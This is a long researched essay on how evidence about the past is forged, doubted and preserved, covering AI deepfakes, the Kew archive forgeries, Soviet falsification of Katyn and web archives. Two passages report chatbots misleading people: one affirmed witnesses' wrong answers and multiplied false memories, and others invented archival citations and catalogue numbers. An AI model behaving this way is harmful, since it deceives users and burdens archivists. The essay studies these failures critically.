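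AI makes such pictures faster to produce and can also animate them. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people a set of photographs and then, after a distracting task, a second set of images or videos. One group saw the same photographs again, a second saw AI-edited versions, a third saw AI-generated videos made from the originals, and a fourth saw AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. Everyone then answered questions about the first set. Videos made from edited images had the strongest effect. People who saw them reported 2.05 times as many false memories as people who saw the unaltered photographs, and were 1.19 times as confident in those memories.

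That experiment tested memory of pictures people had seen shortly before, so the participants were more like eyewitnesses than people learning history. The same is true of the group's work on chatbots. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 200 people watch a video of a robbery and then answer questions about it. Some questions were misleading, such as one implying that the robbers had arrived by car when they had come on foot. People questioned by an LLM chatbot that affirmed their wrong answers formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a written survey. The number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen a week later.

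The participants in that study had seen the robbery minutes earlier and were still misled. Someone who asks a chatbot about a deportation in 1942 has no memory of it to check the answer against. But that person can look up the deportation, which the participants could not do with the robbery.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

Fakes can also do harm without fooling anyone. Pawel Sawicki, a spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial, told the BBC that people had begun commenting "this is an AI-generated photograph" on the memorial's own posts. The signatories of the open letter also worried that users who see many fakes start to question authentic documents. The students who founded the project for authenticating archives consider this the greater risk. LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes* (2026) describes their fear that political actors will dismiss real records as AI fabrications.

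Two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains when people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Holocaust deniers called photographs forgeries long before AI existed, but the accusation now sounds plausible to people who are not deniers.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from a written report or a video, then read a response that the researchers had written for him. In some versions he called the story misinformation and stressed that nobody could know what was true any more. In others he blamed his opponents and urged his supporters to rally. Both kinds of false denial raised support for him and worked better than apologising or staying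 silent.

The denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media. These results offer some comfort to a museum with filmed testimony, but less to an archive, which holds mostly paper. However, the experiments took place before AI could produce convincing video on demand, when people had more reason to believe that a clip was real. A politician's supporters also have a motive to accept his excuse, and most visitors to a memorial's web page have no such motive.

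Warning the public about fakes may make matters worse. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that such warnings did not help people identify manipulated political videos but made them more likely to think that genuine ones were fake. Vaccari and Chadwick's *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) found that deepfakes also created doubt. It showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama, and the clips left viewers uncertain more often than deceived. That uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media, which is at odds with the finding of Schiff and colleagues about the media in general. The two studies used different stimuli and asked about different things, so both results may be right.

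The Auschwitz Memorial replies to fakes in public and asks people to report them, but each reply also reminds its followers that pictures of Auschwitz can be false. A reply that also links to a genuine photograph and explains where it came from would probably do less damage, because it would show people a picture they can trust, though none of these experiments tested this.

### Do people trust recordings or the people behind them?

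Philosophers disagree about how much a society loses when it can no longer assume that recordings are genuine. Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that it loses a great deal. She begins with testimony, meaning anything people learn because someone tells them. Testimony is only as reliable as the speakers are honest and careful.

Rini argues that recordings help keep testimony reliable, and she calls them an "epistemic backstop" for this reason. They can correct testimony after the fact, as when the White House tapes contradicted Richard Nixon's account of Watergate. The possibility of being recorded also gives people a reason to be truthful and careful about what they say. This applies even to statements that nobody recorded, because speakers cannot be sure they aren't being recorded. If fakes become so common that a recording no longer settles anything, liars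 no longer fear exposure, and testimony in general becomes less reliable.

Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that recordings never had this authority on their own. Photographers have staged, retouched and miscaptioned pictures since the nineteenth century. People could still learn from photographs because social norms governed how others took, edited and published them, and anyone who broke the norms risked their reputation. If that is right, fakes that are easier to make put new strain on long-standing norms, and societies would do better to repair the norms and institutions around recordings than to rely on detection software. Habgood-Coote denies that deepfakes threaten a general collapse of knowledge, but he does not deny that they do harm.

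The history of Holocaust evidence supports him. In November 1945, prosecutors at the Nuremberg trial showed an hour-long film of the liberated camps. It opened with sworn statements that nobody had altered the footage, one from the director George Stevens, who had led the filming, and one from a naval officer who had examined it. Even with the film in front of it, the court wanted named people to vouch for where it came from. Rini describes recordings as keeping testimony reliable, but in this case the recording itself relied on testimony.

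Rini could answer that such norms work only on people with reputations to lose. The pages in the BBC's investigation had previously posed as American fire departments and influencers, and their owners could sell them or start again under another name. The sanctions that once restrained newspaper picture desks do not apply to these owners. The old norms also developed when a good fake took skill and time. This is a serious objection to relying on existing norms, but it does not show that recordings got their authority from anything other than norms.

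On the whole, the evidence favours Habgood-Coote's account of what trust depends on. Schiff and colleagues found no general loss of trust in the media, and false denials had little success against video, so the collapse Rini feared had not happened by then. The doubts expressed under the Auschwitz Memorial's posts also fit his account, since Facebook shows pictures from the memorial and from content farms in the same format, with little sign of who is responsible for them. Rini's claim that speakers behave better because someone may be recording them remains largely untested. A fairer test of her prediction would repeat Schiff and colleagues' experiments with participants who have seen what current AI video can do. If false denials now worked as well against genuine video as they did against text, her case would be much stronger.

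## Forged documents planted in the UK National Archives

If trust in a document depends on who vouches for it, documents in a national archive should be among the most trusted. The UK National Archives at Kew, in south-west London, holds government records going back to the Domesday Book of 1086. Between 2000 and 2005, someone planted 29 forged papers in 12 of its files on the Second World War. The forger used typewriters and a laser printer, not AI.

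### Three books and an early warning

All the forgeries supported claims in three books by the British writer Martin Allen. *Hidden Agenda* (2000) accused the Duke of Windsor, who had given up the throne in 1936, of passing Hitler secrets that helped Germany conquer France. *The Hitler/Hess Deception* (2003) claimed that British intelligence had fooled leading Nazis with sham peace talks. *Himmler's Secret War* (2005) alleged that British agents murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on Winston Churchill's orders. Himmler had in fact poisoned himself in British custody in May 1945. Allen denied any part in the forgeries, and no court tried the case.

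Doubts about Allen's evidence began with a letter to "Dear Mr Hitler", apparently written by the Duke, which Allen said he had found in his attic rather than at Kew. Leppard (2008) reports in *Dear Mr Hitler forgeries fool Brits for years* that The Sunday Times had experts examine the letter before deciding whether to serialise *Hidden Agenda*. One thought it was probably a forgery, and another found signs that the writer had used a blank page from an old book. The newspaper turned down the serial, but the book was still published.

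The papers from Kew did not receive this kind of scrutiny for years. According to The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*, an eminent historian of the war wrote in October 2004 to question some of them. This was probably Ernst Haiger, a German professor. Richard Ingrams recalls in the Catholic Herald that Haiger had identified forged papers cited in the Hess book. Staff made a limited examination and reached no firm conclusion. Seven months later, *Himmler's Secret War* was on sale.

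### How the forgeries came to light

In June 2005 a colleague asked Ben Fenton, a Daily Telegraph journalist who knew wartime documents well, to look into the Himmler story. Fenton read the files at Kew. He told the Associated Press that he noticed pencil marks beneath some of the signatures, officials with the wrong titles, and phrases people seldom used in the 1940s, such as "devastating repercussions" (*WWII forgeries seek to defame Churchill*, Daily Herald).

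The Telegraph offered to pay for a private laboratory to test five documents, and the archive agreed on condition that it supervised the work. Audrey Giles, a former head of Scotland Yard's Questioned Documents unit, examined them. Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005) reports that she found laser-printed letterheads on correspondence dated 1945 and pencil tracings under the ink signatures. Laser printers did not exist until the 1970s, so there was no innocent explanation for the letterheads unless someone had swapped the papers.

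The archive then went through the other Kew documents cited in Allen's books, and government laboratories tested those too. Comparing the documents showed that the forger had typed all 29 on four typewriters, although they were supposed to be the work of many officials, according to Lewis in *Writer based books on forged national archive files*. The handwriting of different officials was also suspiciously alike. Each additional forgery supported Allen's story but also gave the examiners more to compare.

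Archivists found further mistakes in the wording, one of which Fenton describes in a Financial Times article excerpted in History News Network's *Martin Allen*. A forged letter from the diplomat Victor Mallet, dated October 1943, gave his title as His Majesty's Ambassador in Sweden. His actual rank was "Envoy Extraordinary and Minister Plenipotentiary", which he was unlikely to get wrong. Many of the forgeries were also in files that had little or nothing to do with what the forgeries said.

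The archive judged six papers likely forgeries without a laboratory test, only because their format, dating and style resembled those of the proven forgeries. These six came from two files. The archive's catalogue lists 14 affected files, so the usual figure of 12 may leave out those two.

Allen offered another explanation in the American edition of the Himmler book, suggesting that after he had seen the genuine documents, someone replaced them with exact replicas, forged clumsily enough to discredit him. A swap could explain the laser printing and the traced signatures, but not Mallet's title, because an exact replica would repeat the original's wording, so the original must have contained the same blunder.

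### The register of readers

The National Archives keeps a record of who orders each file. Lewis reports that Allen was believed to be the only person who had ordered every file containing a forgery. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because investigators had found the forgeries by following his footnotes, and his name was bound to appear against those files. Allen made a similar point to the police, saying he had read everything he could find on his subjects and would inevitably be the one to come across the papers.

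The absence of any other name is more informative, because a different forger would have needed several readers' tickets, an accomplice, or a way to reach the boxes without ordering them. But a register of orders doesn't show what a reader did with a file at the desk.

A search that follows one author's footnotes also misses any forgery that nobody has cited. Fenton thinks the archive probably still holds a few more forgeries from the same source.

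Staff identified 17 likely forgeries and called in the police, who investigated for 13 months. The Crown Prosecution Service concluded that it had enough evidence to charge the suspect with forgery and criminal damage, but that prosecuting him was not in the public interest because of his ill health. The archive dates this decision to 2006, while a Reuters report in Dawn dates it to March 2007. Eight historians, including John Keegan, Antony Beevor and Andrew Roberts, protested in an open letter. Roberts said that letting the forger go unpunished would be "a green light to manufacture evidence".

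### What the archive changed

Until 2005, security at Kew was designed only to stop people taking documents out, according to a Telegraph report excerpted in History News Network's *British police start inquiry into archives forgery*. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Forged Documents in National Archives Change History*, warned that putting forgeries in could do much more harm. He had a point, because a theft deprives historians of evidence, while a forgery gives them false evidence in a file that still looks complete.

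The National Archives installed cameras in its reading rooms in early 2008 and began regular patrols. It says staff and guards now watch closely how readers handle documents, and that it checks new employees for criminal convictions. It could find no earlier forgery in its own history. A spokesperson called the affair a one-off nationally and internationally, but Carter's *Tainted Archives* describes an earlier case in which the con man John Drewe planted false documents in the archives of British art institutions to give forged paintings a convincing history.

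The archive kept the Kew forgeries. In 2007 staff moved them from the files to a separate series, RW 4, under the heading "Records Discovered to be Forgeries in the Custody of The National Archives". The catalogue classes them as "non record material" and gives the file where each one was found. Anyone can order them, along with papers from the investigation.

Because the archive kept the forged papers, a reader who follows one of Allen's footnotes can still find the document and learn why the archive rejected it. If the archive had burned the papers, readers couldn't check the source, and anyone inclined to believe in a cover-up would have had another reason to. Future examiners can also compare suspicious documents with the pages typed on the four typewriters.

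Nobody could put a similar label on every copy of the books. The American edition of *Himmler's Secret War* includes an admission that the Himmler papers were forged, but it repeats the allegations based on them. Ingrams, whose late father appears in the book as Himmler's killer, complains that this false history is still in countless libraries. The archive has corrected its own files, but someone who borrows the book from a library may never see that correction.

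### How a box lends authority

Archivists have too many papers to authenticate each one. They record which office a file came from, and readers reasonably assume that everything in the file came from that office. A letter from an attic has no such record, which may be why The Sunday Times sent the Duke's letter to experts, while the papers from Kew appeared in three books without being tested. The chain of custody at Kew was sound until the file reached the reading room. There a stranger had it for a few hours, and once it was returned, anything added to it looked authentic because it was in an archive file.

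The case also shows that an archive has to check the integrity of whole files as well as individual pages. As far as the investigation established, the forger added papers and left the genuine ones alone, so checking each original page would have found nothing wrong. To notice an addition, the archive would have needed a count or list of everything that belonged in the file, and making one for every file at Kew would be an enormous job.

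Comparing the papers with other records was an easier test, and Fenton pointed out that nothing outside the forgeries supported the allegations. But a lack of corroboration is weaker evidence when the subject is a secret murder, because a defender of the papers can say that the plotters put little in writing.

### Records without ink or paper

Much of the evidence that exposed the forger was physical, including the toner, the pencil lines and the typewriters. An email or a web page has none of these, and may have little to replace them. WARC, the most common format for preserving web pages, is meant to record what a piece of software received from a web address at a given time. But the Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) explains that the format has few compulsory fields, and that someone with technical skill can write a file from scratch, full of invented content, that playback software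 will accept.

Paper documents offer less protection against forgery when people see only scans. Fenton spotted the pencil marks on the originals, and a poor scan might have hidden them. An archive that digitises its holdings still needs to keep the paper.

A digital file can still contain mistakes of language and fact, but AI could help a forger avoid them. A chatbot might well have caught Mallet's wrong title if the forger had asked it to check the letter. It would be less help with details found only in unpublished files, such as which clerk initialled a department's letters in a given month, so historians who know those files would still have an advantage.

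A document that passes every test can still be a forgery. The Centre for the Study of Manuscript Cultures' *How to prove my Written Artefact is not a forgery* notes that experts have strong arguments for exposing forgeries but weaker criteria for establishing authenticity, and also need evidence of provenance. For digital records, they have to rely mostly on provenance.

A digital archive can be better protected against planted documents than the National Archives at Kew was. Readers receive copies, so they cannot add anything to the originals, and a server can log every change and the account that made it. The remaining risk comes from staff with permission to alter files and from whoever deposits the records. A cryptographic check can show that a file has not changed since it arrived, but not that it was genuine on arrival. An archive's own logs would also help little if the state that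 ran it were the forger, as the Soviet state was over the Katyn massacre.

Independent readers remain useful in either case, and many of them can examine the same digital record at once. But they need a reason to look. Forged documents alleging that Heinrich Himmler was murdered led a national newspaper to pay for laboratory tests, while a forged memo that changed the date of a grain shipment by two weeks might never attract anyone's attention.

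### Documents that chatbots invent

A chatbot can make a claim seem backed by an archive by citing a document that does not exist, without anyone planting a forgery there. Futurism reports that in late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives are among the most used in the world, warned that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot may produce "invented catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents", and even platforms that never existed.

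Popular Science's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI* reports that the ICRC also said these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. That is too sweeping, since chatbots sometimes do report finding nothing and many can now search the web. But someone given a plausible reference cannot easily tell whether the chatbot found it or made it up.

Sarah Falls, who heads the Library of Virginia's work with researchers, estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 percent of the reference questions the library receives by email, according to a Scientific American article reposted in beSpacific's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. Only some of those questions contain invented citations, so the share of requests for imaginary documents is lower. The invented citations include both published works and unique manuscripts, and Falls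 says it is much harder to show that a unique record does not exist.

An invented archival document can be harder to check than an invented journal article because archive catalogues often list files but not the individual papers in them. A journal article has a volume and page numbers, so a librarian can open the issue and see what is printed there. Emilia Marcyk of the Michigan State University Libraries says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she cannot definitively prove a reference is false, but can explain where a real article should appear. If a chatbot invents a letter and cites it as part of a real Foreign Office file, the catalogue will show that the file exists, and someone has to go through the papers to find out that the letter isn't among them.

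Gizmodo reports that Falls suggests users seem not to believe librarians who say a record does not exist. The ICRC evidently expected the same suspicion, because its notice assured readers that a missing document "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information", as quoted in heise online's *AI*. Staff at Kew could show a sceptic the toner on the forged letter, but they have nothing to show for a document that never existed. A reader who already suspects a cover-up may take the document's absence as proof of one.

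## Katyn: an official record falsified by its keeper

In the Katyn case, the forger was the government that kept the records, whereas at Kew someone planted forgeries among records that honest archivists kept. In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners. For almost fifty years the Soviet Union told the world that Germany had killed them, while the order for the shootings stayed in the Communist Party's secret files.

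### The killings and the first denial

Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland in September 1939 and divided it between them. On 5 March 1940 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, proposed shooting the captured officers, policemen and officials without summoning them or telling them the charges. *Scurrilous Provocation*, the historian Paul Gregory's study of the Communist Party's file on the case, describes how the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the proposal. Stalin signed at the top of Beria's memo, three other members signed below him, and someone noted in the margin that two more had agreed by telephone. The shootings lasted from 3 April to the middle of May. The NKVD buried 4,421 of the dead in the Katyn forest near Smolensk, and the rest elsewhere.

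When the Polish prime minister, Władysław Sikorski, later asked Stalin where the officers were, Stalin told him "They escaped," according to Polejowski's *The Katyn Deception*. By 1943 German troops held the forest and had found the graves, and Radio Berlin announced the discovery on 13 April. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, hoped the news would turn the Allies against one another. Moscow replied two days later that the Poles had been doing construction work near Smolensk in 1941 and that the Germans had captured and killed them. When the Polish government in exile asked the Red Cross to investigate, Stalin used the request as a pretext to break off relations with that government.

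People in Allied countries had to choose between the word of Hitler's propagandist and that of a wartime ally. Anyone who judged by reputation alone would have wrongly believed the ally.

The date of the deaths would show who was responsible, because the Soviet Union controlled the forest in the spring of 1940 and Germany controlled it in the autumn of 1941. Forensic medicine could not reliably date the deaths at the time. *The Katyn Lie* (Wasilewski, 2020), a detailed reconstruction for Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, says that the investigators of 1943 reached the right answer mainly from documents and witnesses. The latest letters and newspapers on the bodies dated from the spring of 1940, so a convincing Soviet version needed later papers and different witnesses.

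### The Burdenko Commission

The Red Army retook Smolensk on 25 September 1943. Two days later Nikolai Burdenko, a famous surgeon who sat on the state commission for German war crimes, asked permission to start work at Katyn. He had to wait more than three months while security officers prepared the site. Vsevolod Merkulov and Beria's deputy Sergei Kruglov directed the officers. Merkulov was one of the three officials the Politburo had chosen to carry out the 1940 order.

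The officers opened graves and placed papers dated between mid-1940 and mid-1941 beside the bodies. Wasilewski notes that one was a card dated 20 June 1941 from a Stanisław Kuczyński, who had not died at Katyn.

The officers also questioned 95 people. Many had lived under German occupation and could face charges of collaboration, which gave them a strong reason to say what the officers wanted. The officers isolated witnesses who had testified for the Germans until they changed their accounts. Parfion Kiselov, a local man who in 1943 had been an important witness to Soviet guilt, withdrew his testimony in front of foreign journalists in January 1944.

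The public investigation began only after this. On 12 January 1944 the state appointed a commission under Burdenko that included the novelist Aleksey Tolstoy, a senior Orthodox bishop and the head of the Soviet Red Cross, but no Poles. The commission's full title already named "German fascist invaders" as the killers. At the first meeting, on 13 January, Kruglov presented his officers' findings and nobody questioned them. When Tolstoy remarked that the graves ought to contain some documents dated later than 1940, Kruglov assured him that they would.

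Digging in the commission's name began the next day. The members visited the graves on 18 January, had finished with the witnesses by 20 January, and held a press conference for foreign correspondents on 22 January. Seventeen newspapermen made the journey, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Trip to Smolensk and the Katyn Forest* (1944). Kathleen Harriman, the American ambassador's daughter, also went. According to *Stalin's Killing Field*, a history Benjamin Fischer wrote for the CIA, she and three American journalists endorsed the Soviet findings. She retracted her endorsement before Congress eight years later.

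One correspondent, Richard Lauterbach of *Time*, asked why the dead were wearing sweaters and thermal underwear if the Germans had shot them in August and September. A commissioner replied that the nights turned cold in September, and Tolstoy said the prisoners had no other clothes. In its conclusions, the commission dated the killings only to "autumn". Wasilewski suspects that Lauterbach's question prompted the change, and that the organisers used the press conference partly to find such flaws while they could still fix them.

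The commission signed its report on 24 January, twelve days after its appointment, and *Pravda* printed it on 26 January. The text, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Report of Soviet Special Commission*, is full of specific detail. It places the Poles in three road-building camps west of Smolensk and quotes a camp commander who said he could not get railway carriages to evacuate them in July 1941. Three women who worked in a German officers' house describe lorries arriving, single shots in the forest and blood on a corporal's sleeve.

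The report also used German evidence. In it, a schoolteacher says she hid an escaped Pole after the Germans arrived and wrote down his name, Loeck. The Germans' published list of the Katyn dead included a Jusef Loeck as number 3796. If he had been alive in 1941, the Germans must have lied about when he died.

The report put the number of bodies at 11,000, more than twice the number the NKVD had buried there. Soviet experts claimed to have examined 1,380, and Wasilewski thinks even that figure is too high. He compared the published report with the summary that Merkulov and Kruglov had written for internal use and found that the two matched in every important respect. The commission mainly added prestige, since readers abroad would take a surgeon and a bishop more seriously than the secret police.

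The usual checks on a document would not have shown that this report was false, because the commission it names did write and sign it, and nobody needed to alter it afterwards. Critics could only compare it with evidence from elsewhere.

### The charge at Nuremberg

Soviet prosecutors next sought a court judgment confirming the report. They included Katyn in the indictment of the leading Nazis at Nuremberg, which alleged that Germans had killed 11,000 Polish officers in September 1941. In February 1946 they submitted the report as document USSR-54. The transcript in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Nuremburg Testimony on Katyn* shows that the defence lawyer Otto Stahmer challenged it in July.

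The report's precision now made it easier to refute. It named the staff of the 537th construction battalion, under a Lieutenant Colonel "Arnes", as the unit responsible. The real officer, Friedrich Ahrens, was alive and testified that he commanded a signals regiment and had reached Katyn only in November 1941. Each side called three witnesses, and the tribunal left Katyn out of its judgment.

The judges did not say who had killed the Poles, so the trial neither refuted the false version nor gave it a court's backing. Wasilewski argues that convicting Germans of the killings would have been catastrophic for later efforts to establish the truth. In the early 1970s, when the BBC planned a film about Katyn, the Politburo nevertheless drafted a protest to Britain claiming that the tribunal had found Germans guilty of the shooting.

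### Evidence outside Soviet control

The true account survived because people outside the Soviet government held much of the evidence. Families in Poland knew that letters from the camps had stopped in the spring of 1940, more than a year before Germany attacked the Soviet Union. A few witnesses had escaped. The economist Stanisław Swianiewicz, whom an NKVD colonel had pulled out of a line of prisoners waiting for the bus to the forest, later emigrated to the United States.

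The exile government in London compiled a long report on the missing prisoners, and a Polish general gave a copy to American officials in 1947. Émigrés kept publishing collections of documents, and Janusz Zawodny, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the standard scholarly history, *Death in the Forest*.

The United States also had evidence, and withheld some of it from the public. In 1943 the Germans took two American prisoners of war, John Van Vliet and Donald Stewart, to the open graves. The Moscow Times' *Secret Memos Show U.S. Hushed Up Katyn Crime* reports that both men concluded the German claims were largely correct and told Washington so in coded messages. Van Vliet wrote a full report after his release in 1945. The army's intelligence chief, Clayton Bissell, suppressed it, and later told Congress that the country had still needed Soviet help against Japan. President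 Roosevelt had already forbidden his envoy George Earle to publish similar findings.

The U.S. House of Representatives set up a committee in September 1951 to establish which country was guilty and whether American officials had hidden the facts. Led by Representative Ray Madden of Indiana, it heard 81 witnesses, examined 183 exhibits and took more than 100 depositions. On 2 July 1952 it unanimously blamed the NKVD. Fischer acknowledges that politics played a part, because the Korean War was under way and both parties wanted the votes of Polish Americans. But the committee published its hearings in seven parts, so readers could judge the testimony for themselves.

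Moscow refused to cooperate with the committee and had its own 1944 report reprinted throughout the Eastern bloc. From the 1960s, Soviet and Polish encyclopedias mostly left Katyn out. A 1975 Polish censorship rule forbade any attempt to hold the Soviet Union responsible. The Polish authorities also acted against people who spoke about Katyn or commemorated it. Wasilewski counts about a hundred such people or groups of cases, most of them after 1956.

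Poles kept commemorating the victims despite this. From 1974 they gathered in a part of Warsaw's Powązki cemetery that became known as the "Katyn Valley", as Polish History's *We Demand the Truth about Katyn!* describes. In 1981 the Solidarity trade union put up a memorial there inscribed "Katyn, 1940". The police removed it because the date alone implied Soviet guilt. The official monument that replaced it in 1985 blamed "Hitlerite fascism" and gave no date of death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poland Honors Katyn Forest Dead*.

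Some of the best physical evidence came from the German air force, which photographed the Smolensk area on 17 flights between 1941 and 1944. The United States captured the film. Robert Poirier, a CIA analyst, examined it and reported in a CIA journal in 1981 that the ground over the graves had not changed during the German occupation. Later pictures showed the NKVD bulldozing graves and removing bodies. Although the Soviet state could plant papers at Katyn, it could not tamper with the photographs because they were in an American archive.

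### How many people in Poland believed it

No reliable polls exist from the decades when censorship was strictest. The earliest useful figures come from a survey in November and December 1987. *Zbrodnia katyńska i jej znaczenie dla stosunków polsko-rosyjskich* (2020), by the Polish polling institute CBOS, compares it with two later surveys. In 1987, 82 percent of people had heard of the crime, and the institute asked them who was responsible.

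| Who was responsible? (people who had heard of Katyn) | 1987 | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russians / Soviet Union | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Germans | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 16% | 3% | 22% |
| Someone else | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Hard to say | 27% | 12% | 7% |

After more than forty years of official propaganda, only 7 percent gave the official answer. The true figure may have been lower, because the communist government had founded CBOS in 1982 and some respondents may have hesitated to accuse the Soviet Union to its interviewers. But the propaganda did have an effect. Half of those who had heard of Katyn did not name the Soviet Union alone, and more than a quarter could not say who was guilty. *Pamięć o zbrodni katyńskiej i ocena jej znaczenia dla stosunków polsko-rosyjskich*, CBOS's 2008 report, suggests that people who blamed both countries were trying to reconcile the official story with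 what they had since learned.

The 1987 figures cannot show what Poles believed in 1955. By 1987 Solidarity had made Katyn easier to discuss, and the authorities had long relied more on silence than on the 1944 story. The rise in "both" answers between 2008 and 2020 is also hard to interpret, because people answered in their own words in the first two surveys but chose from a list in 2020. CBOS warns against comparing the results directly.

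### The admission and the order

In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Poland's leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, set up a joint commission of historians to examine forbidden subjects in their countries' past. Its Soviet members had no authority to question the 1944 report, but the Polish members criticised it, and in February 1989 a Warsaw weekly published evidence dating the killings to 1940. The next month three senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, advised Gorbachev that it might be wise "to say what really happened".

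Meanwhile, Soviet historians had gained access to several closed archives, though not to the order of 5 March 1940. They found daily records of prisoner transports, bans on the prisoners' mail and lists of men who had "departed" from the camps. Gorbachev was warned in a memo of February 1990 that once the historians published these findings, nobody would believe Moscow's claim that it could find no evidence. On 13 April 1990 the state news agency TASS announced that the NKVD had killed the prisoners. Gorbachev gave Jaruzelski a folder of documents but blamed only Beria and Merkulov, whom Stalin's successors had already executed as criminals.

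The NKVD's guilt was therefore established before anyone released the order, which showed that Stalin and the Politburo had made the decision. In October 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, gave Poland a copy of the order along with 41 other documents. He also used the release to embarrass his political rival Gorbachev, who had almost certainly read the order years earlier.

The order had survived partly because of how the Politburo worked. Stalin liked his colleagues to share responsibility in writing, and anyone who received a copy of such a decision had to return it within 24 hours to a central secret file. This protected the order from leaks, but it also meant that a single decision could destroy it. In March 1959 Aleksandr Shelepin, the head of the KGB, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the secret police had killed 21,857 people and advised him to destroy all the records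 except the minutes of the tribunals that had condemned the prisoners. Khrushchev did not adopt the proposal. Gregory thinks Khrushchev considered the order safe while Poland was firmly under Soviet control, but Fischer says his reasons remain unclear.

If Khrushchev had agreed, historians might still have proved the NKVD's guilt from transport records in other archives, but proving who gave the order would have been much harder. The surviving papers are also incomplete, and historians still lack a list of the prisoners killed in Belarus.

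### Denial after the documents

After 1992 almost no historian defended the claim that the Germans were responsible for Katyn, but it soon returned to Russian politics. In January 1996 the bookshop in the Duma, Russia's parliament, was selling a book that rejected Gorbachev's admission of Soviet guilt. The writer Yuri Mukhin and other deniers call the 1992 papers forgeries. This accusation sounds less absurd than it is because the state had certainly forged Katyn documents before. But the execution order among the 1992 papers agrees with the transport records, the dates of the papers found in the graves in 1943 and the German aerial photographs, and no forger in 1992 could have arranged all of that.

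Other Russians answered Katyn with a counter-accusation. In 1998 Russia's chief prosecutor demanded an inquiry into 83,500 Red Army soldiers who he said had died in Polish camps after the war of 1919–1921. Poland rejected the charge of genocide and offered to search both countries' archives jointly, but Russia did not accept.

In April 2010 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, went to Katyn and called the shootings a crime that nothing could justify. Three days later a plane carrying Poland's president to a commemoration there crashed, killing everyone on board. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, surveyed Russians the following week. The sociologist Alexei Levinson reports in openDemocracy's *After the plane crash* that, despite the news coverage, about a quarter had never heard of Katyn and 47 percent had no view on who the killers were. Seventy-six percent had not previously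 heard that the Soviet leadership admitted responsibility in 1990.

Among Russians over 25 who had a view, about twice as many blamed Stalin's government as blamed Germany. Among younger people, 23 percent blamed Germany and 21 percent blamed the Soviet leadership. Eighteen years after the release of the order, two thirds of these younger respondents did not know that documents proved the NKVD's guilt. Those who did know were more likely to doubt the documents (22 percent of all younger respondents) than to accept them (13 percent).

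In November 2010 the Duma formally acknowledged that Stalin had ordered the massacre. Poland's foreign ministry said this confirmed "that there is no way back" from a dialogue based on truth, according to The Moscow Times (2010). Thirteen years later, a new Russian school textbook correctly stated that the NKVD had shot 22,000 Poles, and Communist deputy Nikolai Ivanov demanded a change. He claimed that the Nuremberg tribunal had "convincingly proven" German guilt, repeating what the Politburo had told Britain half a century earlier. Charter 97 (2023) reports that the Duma's speaker responded by setting up a working group, under his deputy Pyotr Tolstoy, on a possible review of the official assessment.

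In April 2026 the Russian Military Historical Society opened an exhibition called "Ten centuries of Polish Russophobia" at the Katyn memorial. The German historian Klaus Gestwa, quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Niemiecki historyk oburzony tym, jak Putin potraktował Katyń* (2026), says it is meant to turn victims into perpetrators. The Levada survey is too old to show how such efforts have affected Russian opinion, but it did record an early result of this approach. In 2010 Putin had also suggested that Stalin was avenging Red Army prisoners who died in Poland, and more than 10 percent of respondents then named the war of 1920 as a main source of trouble between the two countries. Someone who sees the shootings as revenge can accept that the order is genuine and still feel that the Poles deserved it.

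## Web archives: removed government pages, altered snapshots and blocked crawlers

The Soviet account of Katyn failed partly because people outside the Soviet Union held evidence that Moscow could not reach. Many web pages have no copy outside their owner's control. When the owner edits a page, the new text replaces the old, usually with no sign of the change. Web archives are meant to preserve independent copies. Since January 2025, the US government has removed thousands of pages, the operator of one archive has altered its own snapshots, and hundreds of newspapers have tried to block another archive's crawlers.

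### How a web archive works

The best-known web archive is the Wayback Machine, a free service of the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that Brewster Kahle founded in 1996. It relies on a crawler, a program that automatically requests web pages much as a browser would, saves what the server sends back, and follows the links to find more pages. The archive stores each copy, or snapshot, with the date and time, so a reader can enter an address, pick a date and see the page replayed from the saved files. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, reports that the Archive and its partners save more than a billion addresses a day, and that the collection passed a trillion pages in October 2025.

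Each snapshot also has its own address. Wikipedia's *Using the Wayback Machine* explains that this combines a 14-digit date and time with the page's original address, so anyone can cite a particular version. Two snapshots can show roughly when a page changed. If a health agency's page recommends a vaccine in a snapshot from 30 January but not in one from 3 February, someone edited it in those four days, although the snapshots can't show who or why. The gap might be several months if the crawler seldom visits the page.

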